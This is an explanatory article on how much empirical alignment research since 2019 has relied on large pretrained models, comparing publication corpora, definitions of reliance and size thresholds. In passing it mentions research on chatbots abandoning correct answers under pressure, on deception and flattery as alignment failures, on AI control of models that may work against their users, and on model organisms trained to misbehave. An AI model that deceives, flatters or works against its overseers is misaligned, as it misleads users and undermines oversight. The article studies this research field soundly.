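# Estimating how much empirical AI alignment research has relied on large pretrained models

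## What the share measures and why it is disputed

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In practice, their work overlaps with AI safety research, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET, in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, defines as work to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. Some of this work is theoretical and consists of definitions, arguments and proofs. The rest is empirical, which means that researchers experiment on AI systems or take measurements of them, and publish the results. Since 2019, many of these experiments have used large pretrained models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

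The share is the fraction of empirical alignment publications since 2019 that relied on a large pretrained model. These publications are papers, reports and research posts that use experiments or measurements to test a claim about making AI systems safe or aligned. A publication counts as relying on a model whether the researchers used it through a company's interface, downloaded it, or worked inside the laboratory that built it. No published count gives exactly this fraction.

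People dispute the share because it bears on whether slowing AI development would help or hurt safety. Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have argued that good safety research needs the most capable models, so capabilities and safety advance together. Critics, including the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think capabilities are advancing rapidly while alignment gains little from them.

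### Large pretrained models and how researchers reach them

A language model is a program that predicts text. In *pretraining*, developers repeatedly adjust the model to predict the next word better across a very large and varied body of text. The numbers they adjust are the model's *parameters*, or weights, and their count is the usual rough measure of its size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described an early example, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. It could still answer questions, summarise and translate a little. Pretraining suits research well because a developer pays for one expensive training run, and other people can then use the model for purposes the developer never planned.

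The size at which a model counts as "large" has risen. GPT-2 was considered large in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, but in 2023 Meta presented models of 7 to 65 billion parameters as a smaller, cheaper alternative to the largest models. Any count of publications therefore needs an explicit size threshold.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on narrower material. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 a little more on Amazon reviews, after which it could write a review to match a chosen star rating. OpenAI (2022) describes the more elaborate version that produced ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and trained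 the chatbot to produce replies that scored well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI credits it with large reductions in harmful and untruthful output. A pretrained model can therefore be the object of an alignment experiment, since without a capable model there would have been little to fine-tune.

Researchers get access to such models in different ways, and the type of access limits the experiments they can run. An *API* (application programming interface) lets a researcher's program send text to a model on the developer's computers and receive text back. The developer keeps the parameters, so the researcher can observe the model's behavior and may be able to fine-tune it through the service, but cannot examine its internal calculations. A model offered only in this way is called *closed*. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight*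 model, run it on their own machines, alter it, and examine its internal calculations. This access is very important for interpretability research, the study of how models work inside. Open-source AI requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The developer's staff can also work with a model before anyone outside the company has it.

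A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at the time of the research. An OpenAI employee's experiment on the full GPT-2 in February 2019 therefore used a frontier model, but the same experiment on the same weights in 2023 would not have.

### The releases that changed what researchers could use

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but, citing fears of malicious use, withheld the full model and released only a version with 117 million parameters. In May it released a version with 345 million and shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the complete weights on 5 November. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had already released larger language models by then, so most researchers got the full GPT-2 only after it was no longer the largest.

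OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. The model had 175 billion parameters, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of an API to GPT-3 models. It gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run models this large, and it could cut off people who misused the API. Its programme for academics began with "a very limited number of researchers", had tens of thousands of applicants, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so an alignment researcher at a university had poor odds of getting in that way. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries, who could then sign up and start at once.

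ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, free to use during its preview. It made the technology famous, but a chat window is poorly suited to experiments, which may need thousands of prompts sent in a fixed form and logged. Two releases in early 2023 probably did more for research practice. On 24 February, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a family of models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, whose weights were available under a noncommercial licence to applicants whom Meta approved case by case. Meta argued that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how and why large models work, and had hindered efforts to fix bias, toxicity and false information. On 1 March, OpenAI put the ChatGPT model into its API. In *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, the programmer Willison noted that it was priced at a tenth of OpenAI's previous best GPT-3 model, which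 cut the cost of a scripted experiment by about 90%.

This history makes any trend in the share harder to interpret. A low figure for 2019 to 2021 could mean that alignment researchers saw little use for large models, or that they wanted them but could not get them. Readers cannot always tell which from the publications alone.

The frontier has since come to move within weeks. On 30 September 2026 Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported; general access came on 13 October, with the announcement by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Ten days later Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability from the research group Epoch AI, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind.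 Newer models from all three companies arrived within the next 25 days:

- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a vetting process for cybersecurity or biomedical work.
- 10 November: Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) introduced as the company's strongest model.
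- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra, a date that comes from Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model.

These models make up the public frontier of December 2026. A researcher who ran GPT-6 Astra in late October and publishes in December did frontier research, even though a newer model is on sale by then.

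Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier vary with the source and with what is measured. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Mozilla's September figures gave an average lag of about four months. Barry found a longer lag on cybersecurity skills alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A publication that used only an open-weight model in 2026 may therefore have used a stronger model than any that existed a year earlier, so a non-frontier model is not necessarily weak.

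### Using a model and needing one

Most of the disagreement about the answer comes from the ambiguity of the word "relied". The *use share* is the fraction of publications that used a given kind of model. The *need share* is the fraction whose central result the researchers could not have obtained without that kind of model.

A hypothetical 2024 paper tests whether chatbots abandon correct answers under pressure. The researchers ask the most capable model on the market several hundred factual questions, object to each correct answer, and count how often the model abandons its answer. If a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model would also have done so, at a somewhat different rate, the paper counts towards the use share for frontier models but not towards the need share for them. It still counts towards the need share for large pretrained models in general, because the experiment requires a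 chatbot.

The verdict would change if the researchers had made a narrower claim, such as that the leading chatbot of 2024 gives way a third of the time, because nobody can establish that on a different model. Whether a paper used a large pretrained model is mostly a matter of record, but whether it needed one depends on how its central result is worded, and two careful readers can word it differently.

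The quantities have a fixed order in part. A publication that needed a frontier model needed a large pretrained model, and one that needed a large pretrained model must have used one, which gives

need share (frontier) ≤ need share (any large pretrained model) ≤ use share (any large pretrained model).

These shares can differ widely. In a hypothetical set of ten publications, two train small game-playing agents from scratch and eight use large pretrained models, including five that use a frontier model. Six of the eight study something that only a large pretrained model does, and in one of those six, the effect appears only in frontier models. The use share is then 80% for large pretrained models and 50% for frontier models, while the need share is 60% and 10%. From the same ten publications, someone arguing that alignment research depends on AI progress could correctly cite 80%, and an opponent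 could correctly cite 10%.

Published surveys sometimes use a test that is stricter than whether a paper used a large pretrained model but looser than whether it needed one. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on language models and computer security, included a paper only if its core contribution "would not have been possible in its current form" without a large language model (LLM), a large pretrained model that reads and produces text. That excludes papers that used the model only for incidental chores. But the words "in its current form" make the test easy to pass, since almost any experiment would take a different form with a different tool. The test also counts any work that needed an LLM, regardless of how capable the model had to be.

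Evidence on the use share is mostly indirect. Interest in LLMs has risen steeply across neighbouring fields. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of these models, found that LLM-related papers made up almost 80% of those it collected from ACL, the main family of conferences on language processing, and roughly 30% of those it collected from the preprint server arXiv. Within safety research, *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% of papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, a change it links to the field's turn towards LLMs. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. That decline would by itself raise the use share among all safety papers, but not among empirical ones, since they exclude theory. Both surveys sort papers by topic, which gives only indirect evidence of which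 models the researchers ran.

A 2026 forum study of 521 safety contributions comes closest to a direct answer. Its author judged that 2.7% of the contributions with enough evidence to score required frontier capability for their central result. This figure measures need rather than use, and it covers only frontier models, which many more of the same publications used. The 521 also include purely theoretical work, so even a share of use calculated from the full list would describe a broader population than empirical publications.

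## Choosing which publications to count

Measuring the share requires a *corpus*, the set of publications that forms the denominator. The choice of corpus can largely determine the result. Suppose every paper on chatbot safety uses a large pretrained model, but only 10% of papers on older safety topics, such as the reliability of image classifiers, do. If chatbot papers make up 90% of the corpus, the share is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 91%. If they make up 30%, it is 37%. Two people could label every paper correctly and still get results 54 percentage points apart because they defined safety research differently.

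### How wide to draw the field

The widest corpus belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. It counts research as AI safety if the main subject is making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real-world use. ETO deliberately made this definition broad, so besides alignment with human values it covers explainability, unwanted bias, testing in deployment, and robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working on unusual or hostile inputs. A study of how fog degrades a driving system's cameras would probably qualify. ETO's page for 2019 to 2024 lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, so the total must be close to 56,000. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes an earlier edition with about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

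ETO used a classifier to select these articles rather than reading them all. According to its *Documentation*, staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to label the classifier's training data. In a test against human labels, the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that met the definition of safety research, and 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research met that definition. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles do not meet it. A better classifier would only partly solve this, because human readers using the same definition agreed on just 75% of the articles that two of them had labelled.

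Counts based on conferences are far smaller. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. *Whose Safety?* covered ten conferences, nine of them also on Roytburg and Miller's list, and confirmed 2,182 safety papers out of 69,290. Part of the difference arises because *Whose Safety?* limits "safety" to research on "highly capable systems" and puts research on the robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate class.

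A 2026 tracker of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 accepted since 2019. Papers can also be drawn from curated lists, such as Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, part of the annual series that supplied the 521 contributions in the 2026 forum study. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) collected only 80 papers, all from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

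| Corpus | Years | Safety publications | What counts as safety | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | Very broad, with robustness, explainability and bias | Trained classifier on English-language AI articles |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | Keywords from surveys of the field | Keywords, then a language model; twelve conferences |
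| *Whose Safety?* | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Highly capable systems | Language model in two passes; ten conferences |
| Conference tracker | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 2,328 | Frontier systems and misalignment | Language model; three conferences |
| Arb Research | 2025 edition | About 800 links | Technical work against large unintended effects, without misuse or policy | Curated papers and blog posts |
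| Delaney and Guest | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | Research on safe AI development | Review of three companies' papers |

### Three quarters of the papers come from two years

The tracker is the best of these for following a trend, because it applies one method to every year since 2019. Its makers gave the title and abstract of each accepted paper to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which assigned the paper to AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Each safety paper also got one of 17 subfield labels and a score on a seven-point rubric for how central safety was to the paper.

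The tracker has 9 safety papers for 2019, 26 for 2020, 31 for 2021, 48 for 2022, 101 for 2023, 370 for 2024, 744 for 2025 and 999 for 2026, not counting NeurIPS in 2026. The growth of the conferences explains only part of this rise, because safety papers also went from 0.3% to 8.3% of accepted papers.

Of the 2,328 papers, 1,743 (75%) date from 2025 and 2026, while 114 (less than 5%) date from 2019 to 2022. A pooled figure for "since 2019" therefore mostly describes 2025 and 2026. Changing the use share before 2023 from 100% to zero would move the pooled share by only 4.9 points. Showing how the field changed requires a share for each year, or at least a deliberate choice about how to weight the years.

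The mix of subjects changed too. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a system, was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and much of the robustness work of that time dealt with image classifiers. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and is the largest subfield over the whole period, with 657 papers. Alignment training follows with 457, then adversarial robustness with 298, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) with 286, safeguards with 199, and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) with 164. The other eleven subfields share 267 papers.

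The tracker does not record which models the researchers ran, so it could supply the total number of papers but not the number that used large pretrained models. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) provides a base rate for comparison. It screened 31,505 papers from four large conferences between 2023 and 2025 and judged 15,934 of them, about half, to be focused on LLMs. If 60% of safety papers from those years used an LLM, alignment researchers would differ little from researchers in neighbouring fields.

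### A sample that already contains its answer

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compiled 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. This corpus is less suited to the question than it looks, because they drew it from a pool of 9,439 papers on generative AI. They built the pool by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer" and "foundation model". They also treated all research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their websites as generative AI, apart from system cards, promotional posts and duplicates.

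This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to see what companies and universities study within generative AI, but it makes the sample unsuitable for estimating the use share. A safety paper on a small game-playing agent would normally have been left out, so nearly every paper in the sample involves a generative model. Statisticians call this *selection on the outcome*, because cases were selected based on the property to be measured.

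The sample does give a percentage, but the wrong one. Dividing 1,178 by 9,439 shows that 12.5% of the generative-AI papers concerned safety. The use share runs in the other direction and asks what fraction of safety papers involved such a model. That is

1,178 / (1,178 + *b*),

where *b* is the number of safety papers from the same institutions that the search terms excluded. With *b* = 300 the result is 80%, and with *b* = 1,200 it is 50%. Nothing in the sample helps to choose between them. Even the 1,178 is only a rough count of papers that used a large pretrained model, because a paper about a tiny transformer trained from scratch would also match the search.

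A milder form of the same problem probably affects the narrower conference counts. If a classifier's instructions define safety in terms of frontier or highly capable systems, a paper about cheating by a chatbot is more likely to be included than an otherwise identical paper about a small agent in a maze. The tracker and *Whose Safety?* may both overstate the use share for this reason, though neither provides a way to tell by how much. One could check this by replacing every model name in the abstracts with "an AI system", running the classifier again, and seeing which papers are no longer included.

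### Papers near the boundary

Removing theory and policy papers from a conference corpus should change the estimate little. The tracker has 27 papers on agent foundations, 26 on policy and governance and 8 on strategy, which together make up 2.6% of its total. If 80% of all the papers used a large pretrained model and none of these 61 did, dropping them would raise the share to 82%. However, the tracker's labels will not identify every theory paper. A purely mathematical paper on learning from human preferences would most likely be labeled as alignment training, so someone has to check whether each paper reports an experiment.

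Whether to count robustness papers is a bigger decision. They make up 13% of the tracker's safety papers but only 6% of those in *Whose Safety?*, which has stricter rules for counting attacks on narrow models. Whether to count fairness papers is a bigger decision still, because adding the ethics papers would roughly double Roytburg and Miller's corpus. Many of these probably don't involve a large pretrained model. *Whose Safety?* counted 883 papers on allocative fairness (how automated decisions distribute things like loans and jobs), which researchers usually study with small predictive models.

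Including every paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback would raise the estimate, because nearly all of them would involve a language model. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 such papers on arXiv for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025, and attributes the rise to the technique having become standard practice instead of a safety topic. The 2025 figure is more than twice the 744 papers that the tracker found on all of safety that year. Small changes in search terms also affect the count. The same project first searched for the word "interpretability" alone, which matched almost all of general machine learning, and had to switch to narrower terms.

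Conference proceedings also miss some of the most active alignment research. The tracker contains only 9 papers on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users, and 5 on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Much of this work appears as preprints, reports and forum posts. It usually requires a language model to experiment on, so leaving it out probably lowers the share. I expect the effect to be modest for the whole field but large if alignment research is taken to mean mainly the work of dedicated safety organisations. The tracker's makers could link only 150 of the 954 safety papers they retrieved for 2026 to an organisation or funder on their list, and they call this a lower bound. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to tag new safety papers on arXiv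 every day, could fill part of the gap for recent preprints.

Adding these sources creates duplicates, since one study may appear as a preprint, a workshop paper, a conference paper and a forum post. Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv partly for this reason. ETO instead merges two records if they match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). It also merges records that match on one of these plus the year or the author surnames, and records from the same year with nearly identical text. Matching on titles alone would fail fairly often. At ICML 2026, 45 papers changed their titles significantly between the first and final versions. Uncorrected duplicates inflate the use share if papers on language models circulate in more versions than other papers, which seems likely in a fast-moving subject.

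### Research that companies do not publish

No corpus includes experiments that companies do not publish, and this gap may have grown. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public research declined overall between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they suggest competition as a possible reason.

Some company research is public but easy to overlook. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which the collection seemed to have missed. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the long reports that companies release with new models, although Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards contain a large part of its public safety work.

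The effect of counting unpublished work depends on which share is being estimated. Suppose 80% of published studies use a large pretrained model and 30% use a frontier model, and for every ten published studies there are two unpublished ones, both on a company's own frontier model. Counting the unpublished studies would raise the share using a large pretrained model from 80% to 83%, but the share using a frontier model from 30% to 42%. The amount of unpublished work is unknown, so a count of publications should not be presented as a count of all research.

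### A rule for inclusion

A workable rule is to count a publication if it meets three conditions:

- It first became public in January 2019 or later.
- Its main question is how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, or how to detect and limit the harm when they do not. The test must not mention any kind of model.
- It reports at least one experiment or measurement of its own, in enough detail for a reader to see which system the researchers tested.

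Preprints, workshop papers, forum posts and system cards should all qualify on the same terms, regardless of venue. Different versions of a study should count as one publication, dated to the earliest version, but whoever compiles the corpus should keep every version because researchers sometimes add newer models during revision. The compiler should also label papers on fairness and on the robustness of narrow models as separate groups, so readers can see the estimated share with and without them. Work on human feedback belongs in the corpus only if it tests a claim about safety or alignment, not if it just tries to raise a model's scores.

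No existing corpus follows this rule, but one could be built from existing sources. ETO's safety labels, available as an add-on to OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, would cover the earlier years broadly. The conference tracker extends to 2026, and the annual reviews add forum posts. A random sample from each year of the merged list would be small enough for people to read.

The table shows how each departure from the rule would probably change the share of publications that use large pretrained models. The directions of change are inferred from what the corpora contain, because nobody has yet computed the share under each choice.

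| Choice | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start from papers on generative AI | Up, to nearly 100% | Most papers without such a model never enter |
| Define safety by frontier systems | Up | The topic test partly selects for the model |
| Use ETO's whole category | Down | It has more work on smaller and older kinds of system |
| Pool all years by number of papers | Up | 75% of the tracker's papers date from 2025–2026 |
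| Leave theory and policy in | Down slightly | About 2 points in the tracker's mix if the share is near 80% |
| Add all work on narrow-model robustness | Down, most of all before 2023 | Much of it concerns image classifiers |
| Add all work on fairness | Down | Many papers study small predictive models |
| Add all work on human feedback | Up | Nearly all recent papers involve language models |
| Leave out workshop papers and forum posts | Probably down | Control and model organisms largely disappear |
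| Count each version separately | Probably up | Papers on language models may have more versions |
| Count only company research | Up | These companies mainly build large models |

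## Deciding when a publication relied on a model

Someone has to read each publication in the corpus and label both the role a large pretrained model played and how strongly the result depended on it. A yes or no would lose too much information. For example, one paper may fine-tune a leading chatbot to make it more honest, while another trains a small game-playing agent from scratch and uses the same chatbot only to fix bugs in the code. Both used the chatbot, but only the honesty experiment depended on it.

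### The role of the model

A model is an *object of study* if the paper's central claim is about that model or that kind of model, such as a finding that chatbots flatter their users. It is an *instrument* if it produces or measures something within the experiment, for example by grading answers, writing test questions or playing a user. It is an *assistant* if it helps the researchers code, read or write, and its output is not data in the experiment.

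*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scheme with seven types of study. In four of them, the model is an instrument in the sense used here: it labels text, rates work against a standard, combines findings or generates artificial data, or stands in for human participants. The paper calls the stand-ins "subjects", which is easy to confuse with objects of study.

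One publication can use different models for different tasks. Baltes and colleagues cite DevBench, a test of how well models complete code. GPT-4o wrote the test items, nine models attempted them, and o3-mini graded the results. Someone who recorded only the nine models under test would miss the other two uses. In an alignment paper, the grader may be the only frontier model in the experiment, so missing it would change the frontier share.

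A grading model can also be an object of study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether a major contribution of a paper is to evaluate or improve LLM judges. The judge is an object of study in papers that meet this criterion and an instrument in papers that only needed a large number of grades.

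### How strongly the result depended on it

| Degree | Test | Example | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The researchers discuss the model but did not run it | A paper copies GPT-4's score from another paper | Neither share |
| Used | They ran it, and its output entered the experiment | GPT-4 grades 500 answers | Use share |
| Modified | They changed its parameters or internal calculations | A team fine-tunes Llama to refuse fewer harmless requests | Use share |
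| Integral | Without it, the contribution would not exist in its current form | A new way to monitor chatbots, tested on one chatbot | Use share |
| Impossible to replace | Nothing outside the given class of model could have produced the central result | A behaviour that appears only in very capable models | Use share and need share |

"Mentioned", "used" and "modified" describe what the researchers did, while "integral" and "impossible to replace" describe what the result depends on, so the degrees don't form a single scale. For example, a team may modify a model that a dozen other models could have replaced. The selection test in *Chasing Shadows* is close to "integral".

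The labeller needs to name the possible replacement before judging a model "impossible to replace". For large pretrained models in general, the replacement could be a smaller system or a person. For frontier models, it could also be a weaker large model. People can often replace a model used as an instrument. In one comparison that Baltes and colleagues cite, labelling with GPT-4 took two days and cost $122, while a comparable process with paid crowd workers took several weeks and cost $4,508.

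It is debatable whether those savings mean the model was needed. A researcher with a small budget might never have run the study at 37 times the price. But if a study counts as impossible whenever its cost is high, the need share will depend on how much money the researchers had. It is clearer to label such a model "replaceable at higher cost" and calculate the need share with and without those cases.

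### Why assistance needs its own column

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day. The average reported saving was almost seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that the survey had 637 respondents. Of these, 46.6% used AI tools intensively in their research, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes, and 7.2% rarely or never.

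The proportion of publications with at least one such user is higher, because most have several authors. If each of four authors independently has a 46.6% chance of being an intensive user, the chance that at least one is an intensive user is 1 − 0.534⁴, or about 92%. If 80% of publications use a large pretrained model as an object of study or an instrument, and 92% of the rest had one as an assistant, counting assistance would raise the share from 80% to 98.4%. The share in chemistry might be nearly as high, so we would learn almost nothing about alignment research in particular from this figure.

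The calculation is rough. The survey's respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and its definition of AI included specialised scientific models. Even a scientist who often uses AI may not have used it on a given paper. However, alignment researchers probably use language models more than the average scientist does.

Publications also record assistance unevenly. NeurIPS (2025) asked authors to describe an LLM if it was an "important, original, or non-standard component" of their method, but did not require them to declare help with writing or editing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section that covers, among other things, whether AI proposed hypotheses, implemented methods or interpreted results, but only recommends reporting help with drafting or literature searches. A rise in recorded assistance could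 therefore come from a change in the rules. ICLR's list also mixes roles, since it includes both generating synthetic data, which uses a model as an instrument, and helping with hypotheses.

Models can help with more than polishing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, but scientists exploring new directions also often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. At some point a model contributes too much to be called an assistant.

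### When a model does the research

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are the hardest case for this scheme. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a research problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, models that work through many steps with tools and little supervision. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum.

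The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open-weight models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

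(student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

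Wen and colleagues used Claude as both an object of study and an instrument, though someone who looked only at the models in the main experiment would label this a study of small open-weight models. The researchers chose the Qwen models partly because each training run took less than two hours, and Anthropic uses open-weight models for all projects in the fellowship programme behind the study. Claude was an object of study, even though it did work an assistant would normally do, because the paper's central claim is that AI agents, here Claude, can outperform human researchers on this problem. It was also an instrument because the researchers had it sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and score the complexity of their code.

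The verdict varies with the definition:

| Definition of reliance | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or tested a model of at least 1 billion parameters | Yes | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Trained or tested a model of at least 7 billion parameters | Only in a follow-up | Claude Sonnet 4, whose size Anthropic has not published |
| Made a frontier model an object of study | Yes | The central claim is about agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 |
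| Used any large model, even as an assistant | Yes | Claude did most of the research |
| Needed a large pretrained model | Yes | The claim is about AI agents |
| Needed a frontier model | Unclear | An older agent might also have beaten 0.23 |

If the central claim is only that some training method recovers 97% of the gap, the study did not necessarily need a frontier model, since a person might have found that method with more time. If the claim is that agents can outperform two researchers working for a week, the study needed an agent, but one that only had to recover more than the 23% of the gap that the humans recovered. The Claude agents recovered almost three times as much as the humans even when they were not assigned different research directions, which slowed them down.

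In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. This reliance on a large model is easy to miss because the models the agents trained in the main experiments had only roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The rules prohibited training data distilled from Claude or any other frontier model, so the agents could not just train the small models to imitate Claude. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had no chance to revise theirs after seeing results.

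Chen and colleagues ran agents on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. A labeller who read only the list of target models would miss these experiments and record 7 billion parameters as the maximum. The Opus experiment required access from inside the company because it modified a large closed model. The study also appeared under another title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), so the corpus could include it twice.

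### Borderline models

Some models are pretrained but not obviously large, and others are part of a larger system. It helps to ask separately whether the model was trained on broad data for later reuse and whether it passes the size threshold.

**BERT** is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers pretrained it on general text for others to fine-tune, so it is clearly a pretrained model. The two main versions in *BERT* (2018) have 110 million and 340 million parameters, so both fall below a threshold of 1 billion.

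**ImageNet classifiers** learn to sort photographs into 1,000 fixed categories. Researchers have often reused them for other visual tasks, and the BERT paper described them as "large pre-trained models". They are small by current standards (ResNet-50, a common one, has about 25 million parameters), and their training data is narrow. Counting them would add much of the older robustness research to the use share.

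OpenAI released **CLIP** in 2021, after training it to match images with captions on 400 million image-caption pairs. It is closer to a modern large model than an ImageNet classifier is, because it can recognise categories from a written description without further training. Its published versions have fewer than 1 billion parameters, so it counts only if the threshold is set below that.

**Small transformers trained from scratch** should not count. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and interpretability researchers often train tiny ones on a single task, such as arithmetic, to see how they solve it. These networks share a design with large pretrained models but were not pretrained on broad data. If a company trains a new 7-billion-parameter model on web text to test a safety idea, that model should count, even if nobody reuses it.

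**Reinforcement-learning agents** learn by trial and error from a reward. An agent may be tiny but have a pretrained component. For example, CLIP could supply a simulated robot's reward by scoring how well each camera image matches the words "a tidy room". The size test should apply to CLIP, which is an instrument unless the paper's claim is about using pretrained models as a source of reward, in which case it is an object of study.

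### Size and frontier thresholds

The simplest size threshold is a parameter count. A threshold of 1 billion includes the full GPT-2 but excludes BERT. A threshold of 7 billion also excludes GPT-2 and the Qwen models in Wen and colleagues' main experiment. Parameter counts are easy to find for open-weight models, but companies often keep them secret for closed ones. Parameter counts also don't reflect how much data a model was trained on.

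*Position* (2023), a paper on how researchers define and describe LLMs, instead defines "large" by the amount of training data, with a threshold of 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This includes BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, and even tinyBERT, a compressed version with only 4.4 million parameters. That definition may suit research on language, but it would make the share of research that relied on large models almost the same as the share that relied on any pretrained language model.

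Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For a typical language model, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

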